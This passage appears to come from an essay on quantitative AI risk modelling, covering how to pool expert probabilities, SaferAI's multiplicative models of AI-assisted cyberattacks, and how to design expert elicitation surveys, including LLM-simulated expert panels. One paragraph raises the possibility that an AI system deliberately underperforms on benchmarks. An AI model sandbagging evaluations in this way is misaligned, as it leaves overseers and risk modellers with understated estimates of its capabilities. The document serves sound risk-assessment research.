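An analyst who averages the experts' probabilities for each step before multiplying them gives the doubters as much weight on the sixth step as on the first, even though the sixth estimate assumes that five steps they thought unlikely have already happened. Yudkowsky criticised Silver for the same failure to update, though in a single forecaster's estimate rather than a panel's.

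As with Anna and Ben, the pooled distribution can contain a dependence that no expert believes in. Even if every expert thinks the steps are independent, conditioning on the first step raises the pooled probability of the second from 0.50 to 0.82. This does not show that preventing the first step would make the second less likely to occur on its own.

Averaging first can also make a risk look too large. If half of the experts give two steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the rest give 0.1 and 0.9, the averages multiply to 0.25, but every expert's own product is 0.09. Averaging each step separately is safe only if knowing which experts are right about one step doesn't help predict which are right about the next. That might be true if one step depends on chip production and another on election law, but it is less plausible when several steps depend on how difficult it is to control advanced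 AI. The same caution applies to weighting experts separately for each table of a Bayesian network, because this ignores how each expert's answers are related across tables.

### A survey that mixed people's answers

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) took the mixing of answers further. Bates asked 42 readers of online forums about a version of Carlsmith's steps that assumed advanced AI would be built and had no 2070 deadline. A computer then picked one person's answer at random, separately for each step, and multiplied the answers together. It did this 5,000 times. The technique came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why people have seen no alien civilisations.

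About half of the simulated totals were below 3%, while about one in twenty was 50% or more. Low totals are common because one low answer is enough to produce them. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a final answer of 100% can't raise that. Bates concluded that the world is more likely than not to be one where the risk is below 3%, and gave a best estimate of 1.6%. (The match with the six-step example is a coincidence.)

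Readers objected that people who are optimistic about one step tend to be optimistic about the others, and that drawing each answer from a different person removes this correlation. In the six-step example, half of the experts put the risk at 53%, but only one in 64 random mixtures of answers would reproduce that view. Bates called this the strongest argument against the method and, in reply to a reader's suggestion, multiplied each respondent's own answers together.

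| | Simple average of the totals | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed across people | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing nearly halved the simple average. Some of that drop may come from missing answers, but a drop would be expected if people's answers rose and fell together. Bates considered an error of this size tolerable when opinions differ by a factor of ten or more.

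The choice of average mattered much more than the mixing of different people's answers. Geometric averaging is a respectable way to pool opinions, but Bates describes the simulated totals as worlds that we might be living in, and the law of total probability requires a simple average over possible worlds. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a risk is 50% or 0.01%. The overall risk is about 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1%. Under Bates's interpretation, the best estimate should therefore be 9.6%, or 17.3% if each person's answers are kept together.

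The survey also provides some evidence on the multiple-stage fallacy. Respondents estimated the risk directly as well as through the separate steps, and Bates found that the two results roughly agreed. Splitting the question into steps therefore doesn't seem to have lowered their estimates much. But they answered both kinds of question in one survey, so they may have adjusted one answer to fit the other.

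### SaferAI's models of cyber risk

In December 2025, researchers at the AI risk organisation SaferAI and outside colleagues published multiplicative models of a nearer danger, the use of AI by cybercriminals and hostile states. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine scenarios, each with a particular kind of attacker, target and attack. In each scenario,

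expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

The probability of success is itself a product over the steps that an attempt requires.

The researchers began with a baseline in which AI gives attackers little or no help. They took the figures from past incidents and statistics, and a specialist reviewed each scenario. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three.

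The researchers then needed to estimate how each factor would change as AI improved. They represented levels of capability with benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty, usually about five per factor. A typical question was, in effect, "If this is the hardest task an AI model can solve, how likely is a group with full access to that model to complete this step?" Solving a task meant succeeding more than nine times in ten. Experts also had to infer what else such a model could do, since no benchmark task matches a step exactly.

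Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts covered one scenario with ten factors and five capability levels, so each made 50 estimates. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those values. They followed the IDEA protocol, in which experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then answer again. They disagreed much more about numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars than about probabilities, and they disagreed more at higher capability levels. Language models simulating experts produced estimates for all nine scenarios.

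A computer then combined the answers through a Bayesian network. It picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from curves fitted to that expert's answers, and calculated the damage. Repeating this many times gave a distribution of yearly damage for each level of AI capability. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

### Where these models keep dependence and where they lose it

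Taking all the values from one expert at a time avoids the mistake in the six-step example. It amounts to multiplying each expert's values before averaging across experts, so if an expert is pessimistic about every factor, that expert's product reflects it. The capability level also links the factors, because a more capable model can change all of them together.

The links between steps are less well justified. Experts judged each step assuming that the previous one had succeeded, but the chain rule requires them to assume that all the earlier ones had. Murray and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the total because failure at any step ends the attack. That is true if success at one step implies success at every earlier step, but not in general. In the example of software, chips and laboratories, using 0.80 for the third development instead of 0.875 lowers the total from 0.35 to 0.32.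 The difference could be larger in a longer chain, unless the experts were already assuming that every earlier step had succeeded.

The researchers also did not ask how each expert's uncertainties were related. Suppose one expert thinks there will be either 100 attackers with a 2% chance of success each or 300 attackers with a 10% chance, because both figures depend on how useful AI proves to be. If the two cases are equally likely and each attacker tries once, the expected number of successes is (2 + 30)/2, or 16. A simulation that draws the two figures separately gives 200 × 0.06, or 12. It also gives the worst combination a probability of 25% instead of 50%, so the error is greater for the bad years that matter most to an insurer.

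Murray and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give the same example of a missing link, that more people may try an attack if it is more likely to work. They considered using copulas to represent such links but left them out for simplicity. The researchers can add a shared cause to the network as an extra event with arrows to several factors, but only if they have identified it.

Assuming independence can make a risk look larger as well as smaller. Some steps can be achieved by alternative routes, and the models treat success on one route as independent of success on another. If two routes each have a 50% chance, independence gives a 75% chance that at least one works. If success on one route raises the chance on the other to 80%, the chance that at least one works is only 60%. Whether the overall estimate is too high or too low therefore depends on the mix of required steps and alternative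 routes.

One error could affect all nine scenarios, because the models rely on benchmark results being accurate measures of what an AI system can do. If evaluators didn't draw out a system's full abilities, or the system deliberately underperformed, all the estimates based on those results would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility, once modelled, to outweigh every other source of uncertainty, but they leave the modelling to future work.

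The finished network is also not a complete joint distribution. It gives the probability that a whole attack succeeds, but Murray and colleagues note that it can't be used to work out other probabilities, such as the chance that one step succeeds given that another did. A defender who learns that attackers have mastered one step therefore can't use the network to update the risk at the other steps.

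### Problems that remain unsolved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include several of the SaferAI researchers, draws on a workshop with 22 experts. It reports that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, and says that this "is rarely justified". An AI model that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at others, because its capabilities tend to improve together.

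Analysts could ask experts about every pair of parameters, but ten parameters have 45 pairs. Jackson and colleagues warn that the added quantities may be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of including them, which they see as a reason to keep models small. Analysts could instead look for a common cause. If general AI capability explains most of the correlation among ten parameters, they need ten links to that cause instead of 45 between pairs. SaferAI's capability levels partly serve this purpose, but they can't capture the uncertainty that remains once the level is known.

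Nobody has settled how finely to divide a scenario. Small steps are easier to match with benchmarks and show where a defence would help most. But Murray and colleagues point out that experts who judge narrow steps may each imagine a different way of carrying them out, so the product of their estimates may not describe any coherent scenario. Workshop participants also doubted that the available data could support very detailed models. However small the steps, a set of scenarios covers only some of the ways things could go wrong. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating many of these estimates as lower bounds, which can help people compare defences but can't show that a system is safe.

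Most of the models are also static, but attackers and defenders respond to each other within days and AI systems change within months. Modelling those responses would require more parameters and more links between parameters. The alternative is to rebuild the models often, but workshop participants feared that the field lacks the resources.

Jackson and colleagues favour building several models with different structures and comparing them. Two models that give different estimates of the yearly damage may still show that the same defence would reduce it most. But similar results are less reassuring if all the models share the same error. For example, ten models that treat the steps as independent could give similar estimates that all understate the risk.

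These risk models are hard to check against reality because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened. Researchers can test parts of them with uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model's help. If the measured gain is far from what the experts predicted for that step, the estimate needs to change. Repeating such studies with several AI models would also show whether the gains at different steps rise together, which is missing from the experts' 50 separate estimates.

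## How should a survey of AI experts be designed?

Each expert in the cyber risk study made 50 estimates, which still did not determine a full joint distribution. About 30 answers per expert are enough for eight yes-or-no AI developments if the experts first agree on which developments directly influence which others. Werner and colleagues recommend settling this before asking for any numbers. The experts then receive training, give marginal probabilities, and then give conditional ones. Finally, they see what their answers imply and can revise them.

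### Eight developments that someone can check

This possible set of developments extends the five-event network used earlier. The last column counts the conditional probabilities that each expert has to give.

| Development | Counts as having happened if | Direct influences | Conditional answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment boom in 2028 | The five biggest spenders on AI data centres report spending over $1.5 trillion that year | None | 0 |
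| Serious incident by 2029 | An official inquiry blames an AI system for at least $1 billion of damage | Investment | 2 |
| Rapid progress by 2030 | Most members of a panel named in advance agree that AI and robots can do 90% of occupations more cheaply than people | Investment | 2 |
| Licensing law by 2031 | A US federal law requires a licence to train the most capable models | Progress, incident | 4 |
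| Theft by 2032 | A developer or government confirms that outsiders copied one of the five highest-rated models | Progress | 2 |
| AI agents in power grids by 2033 | Operators of most US grid capacity report that agents act without human approval | Progress, law | 4 |
| Fall in work by 2034 | US labour force participation averages below 58% for a year | Progress | 2 |
| Large harm by 2035 | Official inquiries attribute at least 10,000 deaths to AI failures or misuse | Theft, grids | 4 |

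Each question must say who will decide the answer and when, whatever threshold it uses. Even carefully worded questions can turn out to be ambiguous or impossible to resolve. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people to forecast 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish. The agencies that collect the data had reviewed the questions beforehand. Two questions were still ambiguous, which seems to have scattered the answers widely. A third, on stranded turtles, was never resolved because the method of collecting the data changed during the survey. AI companies and benchmark operators can also change what they report, so each question should name a second source in case the first disappears.

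The experts also need the same background assumptions. Werner and colleagues retell an example by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, in which a hammer hits a watch and the glass breaks. Most people blame the hammer, but if they are told that this happened during a test in a watch factory, they more often blame a defect in the glass. Designers of an AI survey should therefore tell experts once, for all eight developments, whether to allow for wars and economic crises. In the AI Impacts survey, only the question about tasks included such an instruction.

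### Influences before numbers

Each expert should first draw the arrows alone. Werner and colleagues warn that if a group draws the diagram together, one dominant person may dictate it or the others may go along without criticism. The facilitator then combines the drawings, and the group discusses only the arrows on which the drawings differ.

Experts can test whether they were right to leave out an arrow by answering a question about it. For the arrow from rapid progress to the large harm, the facilitator would ask, "Suppose you already know whether a theft has occurred and whether agents run the grids. Would learning that progress was rapid change your probability for the harm?" If several experts say yes, the group can add the arrow, which requires four more answers from each expert, or look for an intermediate development that it forgot.

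When the group can't agree on whether to include an arrow, keeping it is safer. An expert who sees no link can give the same probability with and without rapid progress, but an expert who sees one can't express it if the arrow is missing.

Drawing the diagram first also improves the later answers. People's knowledge of a subject is often fragmented, and discussing influences helps them recall pieces they would otherwise neglect. Werner and colleagues add that experts are more comfortable putting numbers on a diagram they built themselves.

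### Private answers in two rounds

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a good way to collect experts' probability estimates. Experts study each question and answer it privately. They then see everyone's anonymous answers, discuss why the answers differ, and privately answer again. The analyst combines the second set of answers with a formula, so the experts don't have to agree.

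*A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) describes IDEA's four-step question for quantities. For AI revenue in 2030, the question would run as follows.

1. What is the lowest figure you find plausible?
2. What is the highest?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies within your range?

Suppose an expert gives a best estimate of $1 trillion, a range of $0.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion, and 60% confidence in that range. To compare her range with those of experts who chose other confidence levels, Hemming and colleagues would convert it to 80% confidence by multiplying the distance from the best estimate to each end by 80/60. This gives a range of $0.47 trillion to $1.8 trillion, which she can change in the second round if it doesn't match her view. Earlier experiments found that people are less overconfident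 when they choose the confidence level themselves.

The format doesn't specify whether the best estimate is a mean, a median or the most likely value, or how the remaining 20% of the probability is divided below and above the range. Hemming and colleagues therefore considered it unsuitable for the scoring in Cooke's classical model. Experts should instead give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for seed questions, and for arrival dates if the analyst plans to join them with copulas. The first three steps are enough for the eight yes-or-no developments, because the joint distribution uses only the best estimate. The range shows how firmly the expert holds that estimate.

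In the reef study, a group's average almost always did better than its individual members, and the second round improved both individual and group judgements. Of the 58 people who completed that round, 45 changed at least one answer. One participant had entered 60 starfish per survey tow, apparently confusing the question with one about coral cover, and corrected this to 0.6 during the discussion, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

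Other evidence favours the IDEA protocol. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* mentions early studies in which IDEA performed well relative to prediction markets. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, written by people who helped develop IDEA, reports that the protocol has helped groups predict which research findings will replicate. But the reef forecasts were for single quantities that became known within about six months. They don't show that discussion improves conditional probabilities for the 2030s, and a misreading is easier to correct than a mistaken view of how AI will develop.

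Hemming and colleagues found no clear link between participants' professional or demographic background and their performance. An organiser who can't identify the best forecasters in advance should recruit a varied panel. Asking experts to recommend one another may make the panel less varied. In the reef study, participants recommended 85 men and 37 women as experts.

### From single probabilities to a joint table

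Training should include practice questions that resolve quickly. Jiang and colleagues suggest asking for the temperature at noon the next day. For a survey about dependence, the facilitator could add "If it rains tomorrow, how likely is it to be below 10°C at noon?" and then reverse the condition to show people the difference. Werner and colleagues advise care with the word "effect", because textbooks that explain independence as one thing having no effect on another make it sound causal. It is clearer to say that learning about one thing would not change the expert's probability for the other.

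The experts then give eight marginal probabilities, followed by the 20 conditional probabilities in a later sitting. Werner and colleagues say that covering both in one session is tiring, but two workshops are harder to arrange. An online form avoids the problem because the experts can stop and return later.

Seven of the developments have direct influences, so the survey obtains the probability of each in two ways, by asking for it directly and by calculating it from the conditional answers. The form should not show which answers would be coherent until the expert has given her own, because showing them earlier would hide the contradictions that this overlap is meant to reveal. Werner and colleagues also warn that fixing the limits on coherent answers in advance can make questions much less intuitive.

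Suppose an expert gives rapid progress and the theft of a leading model a probability of 0.25 each. She then puts the probability of theft at 0.30 if progress is rapid and 0.10 if it isn't. The form can show her the result as 1,000 possible futures.

| | Rapid progress | No rapid progress | Total | Her direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 75 | 75 | 150 | 250 |
| No theft | 175 | 675 | 850 | 750 |
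| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The expert's conditional answers imply a theft in 150 of 1,000 futures, but her direct answer was 250. To reconcile them, she could lower her direct answer to 0.15 or raise the probability of theft without rapid progress to 0.23. If she changed only the probability of theft given rapid progress, she would have to raise it to 0.70, which she may find absurd. The form should save her original answers and prompt her for a reason before she changes one.

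The facilitator can test the diagram with two extra questions that ask the expert directly for the probability of a large harm with and without rapid progress. If the diagram implies 0.10 with rapid progress and she says 0.20, the facilitator can ask whether she made a mistake in one of the tables or believes in a link that the diagram leaves out.

Eight developments have 256 possible combinations, too many for an expert to inspect one by one. The form could show her the ten most likely combinations, the ten most likely ones that include a large harm, and a table like the one above for any pair of developments she chooses.

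### Where the experts need to agree

IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In a traditional Delphi study, experts answer separately, receive an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise over several rounds until their answers converge. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) say in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round study usually takes three to four months. IDEA has only two rounds, lets experts question one another directly, and doesn't aim for convergence.

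The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) goes further towards consensus. Experts meet, discuss their individual judgements and settle on a single distribution for the group. Jiang and colleagues prefer IDEA for rare diseases because the specialists live far apart and SHELF requires a face-to-face meeting. They say they can't compare the accuracy of the two methods because the true quantities are unknown.

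Experts in an AI survey need to agree on the definitions and the diagram, because otherwise they are answering different questions. But consensus on the numbers would hide disagreements that can change the result, as in the earlier example of a six-step disaster. SHELF makes more sense for a small team of specialists who must produce one table together, such as security researchers estimating the risk of theft. Even then, they should record their individual answers before the meeting.

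### About seven hours per expert

The diagram saves more time than any other part of the design. The table is based on the assumption that each first-round answer takes five minutes, including writing a short reason.

| Way of asking about eight developments | Answers | First-round time |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 255 | 21 hours |
| Marginals and every pair in both directions | 64 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
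| Marginals and a diagram with up to three influences each | 54 | 4 hours 30 minutes |
| Marginals and one ratio per pair | 36 | 3 hours |
| Marginals, the ten-arrow diagram and two checks | 30 | 2 hours 30 minutes |

The ten-arrow design also needs about 90 minutes for the diagram, 30 for training, and 60 for reviewing the implied tables and answering again. Jiang and colleagues found that 15 minutes was enough to discuss two quantities, so discussing the 12 most disputed answers would take another 90 minutes. The total is seven hours, slightly less than the economists spent on their survey.

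With up to three influences per development, the burden on experts would be close to that of the cyber risk study. In that study, Murray and colleagues asked each expert for 400 numbers, four per estimate in each of two rounds, and the work took weeks or months. Some answers suggest inattention. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same figure for all five levels of AI capability.

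To save time, Murray and colleagues did not ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. But skipping conditions because they are unlikely would be a mistake in a survey about rare harms. In the five-event network, theft and AI agents in power grids occur together only 6% of the time, but those cases account for more than a quarter of the probability of a large harm.

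Many of the experts invited will decline or drop out. Of the 305 people Hemming and colleagues invited, 58 finished both rounds, and nine of the 43 experts approached for the cyber risk study took part, about one in five in each case. IDEA's guidelines recommend 10 to 20 experts, so an organiser who wants 20 should expect to invite about 100, or more than 600 if the response rate is as low as in the economists' survey. Jiang and colleagues advise recording why people decline, since those who accept may hold stronger opinions.

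### What is lost by splitting the questions

An organiser could shorten the survey by giving each expert all eight marginals but only a third of the other questions. Each expert would then give 14 to 16 answers, which takes about 75 minutes instead of 150. But getting 20 answers to each conditional question would require 60 experts. The first round would take 77 hours of expert time instead of 50, because all 60 would answer the marginals.

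Splitting the questions among experts also means that nobody's full set of answers can be tested for coherence. An expert who answers both questions about theft can still compare those answers with her own marginals, as in the table of 1,000 futures. But if she instead gives the four conditional probabilities of a large harm, she can't check them the same way, because she wasn't asked the questions that determine her probability of theft and AI agents in power grids occurring together. The analyst can check only that her direct probability of harm lies between the lowest and highest of the four.

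The other loss is the connection between one person's answers to different tables, which also disappeared when Bates mixed answers from different respondents.

A compromise is to have about 20 experts answer every question and a larger sample answer shorter forms. The full answers show how each person's views fit together, and the short forms show whether the 20 are unusual. The survey software should assign the short forms at random. *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates* let ecologists choose from as many as 33 species groups and nine land uses, so that they could judge only what they knew. If AI experts chose their own questions, those most worried about theft might be more likely to answer the questions about it.

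### Language models as simulated experts

Language models can answer such a survey in minutes. Lorenz and Fritz built panels of five simulated experts by telling a model to answer as, for example, a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Another instance of the model summarised the panel's first answers, and the simulated experts then revised their answers. Repeating the part of the cyber risk study that humans had done took 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1.

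The researchers first tested the panels of simulated experts on scores that were already known. Each panel saw how various AI agents had scored on a cybersecurity benchmark and estimated the score of an agent that was left out. With GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true scores was 0.91 to 0.98 on three benchmarks, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Most of the panels' accuracy disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the estimates relied on prior knowledge about the agents. The panels' uncertainty estimates were less accurate, and the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

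These tests are much easier than forecasting a law or a disaster, and the panels were less reliable where nobody knew the answer. Murray and colleagues compared their human experts with five simulated ones based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Lorenz and Fritz gave the same scenario to other models. The median human estimate for the most capable AI was 30 groups of attackers, compared with 27 from GPT-5.1 and 175 from Opus 4.1. No simple correction would fix all three models, because their errors go in different directions.

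The simulated experts' predictions were also inconsistent in a way the humans' rarely were. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes predicted that an AI that could solve a harder task would help attackers less, although the instructions said that this AI could solve all the easier tasks too.

Simulated experts tend to share mistakes. In the ransomware scenario, the briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. The intended answer started from $550,000, as the human experts' answers did. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The fifth member of the Opus panel read the question correctly and answered $575,000, but cut its answer to $275,000 after seeing the others' figures. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every panelist's first answer for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000.

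More simulated experts would not have solved this. If the errors of n panelists have equal variance and every pair has a correlation of ρ, averaging them is only as good as averaging this many independent panelists:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

If the errors of simulated experts have a correlation of 0.9, five of them provide as much information as 1.09 independent experts, and 100 provide as much as 1.11. Ten human experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 provide as much as 2.7 independent experts. These correlations are only illustrations, but Lorenz and Fritz did find that changing the model affected the answers more than changing the role. First answers differed by 2.4 percentage points between roles on the same model, and by 4.8 points between models given the same role. After the panels saw their feedback, the differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points.

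All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. But language models were trained on many published forecasts of AI. If their answers match those of human experts, they may be repeating what the experts wrote, so the agreement is weak evidence that either set of answers is right.

Simulated experts are most useful for testing the survey before people take it. A few dollars' worth of answers could have exposed the ambiguity in the ransom question. Models can also suggest missing arrows, and an analyst can rerun the models cheaply after news that would make a human survey out of date. The results should show each model's forecasts separately, apart from the human ones, and should never count models as extra members of the panel.

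### What to publish

The organisers should register their plan before the first expert answers. Jiang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration recommends this for elicitations used in clinical trials. The plan should fix the repair method and the weights, because an analyst who chooses them after seeing the answers can change the result. In the running example, the choice of distance alone changed the probability of harm without rapid progress almost sevenfold.

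If the organisers publish each expert's answers under a code that stays the same across all questions, other researchers can multiply one person's probabilities together before averaging across experts. They can also repeat the study more easily. Lorenz and Fritz found few human studies that they could reproduce in detail, because most don't release individual estimates and briefing materials. With only 20 experts, the organisers should leave out job details that would identify someone.

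The published data should include the experts' first answers, their revised answers, and any answers that a formula adjusted to make the probabilities consistent, along with the distance measure the formula minimised and how far it moved each answer. If experts are weighted by their scores on seed questions, the data should also include those scores and the results with equal weights. The same file should contain the exact wording of the questions and the rejected versions of the diagram.

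The organisers should show how much the results depend on the links between developments. In the five-event network, the probability of theft is 0.15 and that of AI agents in power grids is 0.30. The probability of both is 0.06 according to the diagram, 0.045 if they are independent, and anywhere from 0 to 0.15 if only the marginals are known. A reader who doubts the diagram can check whether a decision would change within that range. The organisers should also publish both the average of the experts' joint distributions and the joint distribution calculated from their averaged tables, because the two can differ greatly.
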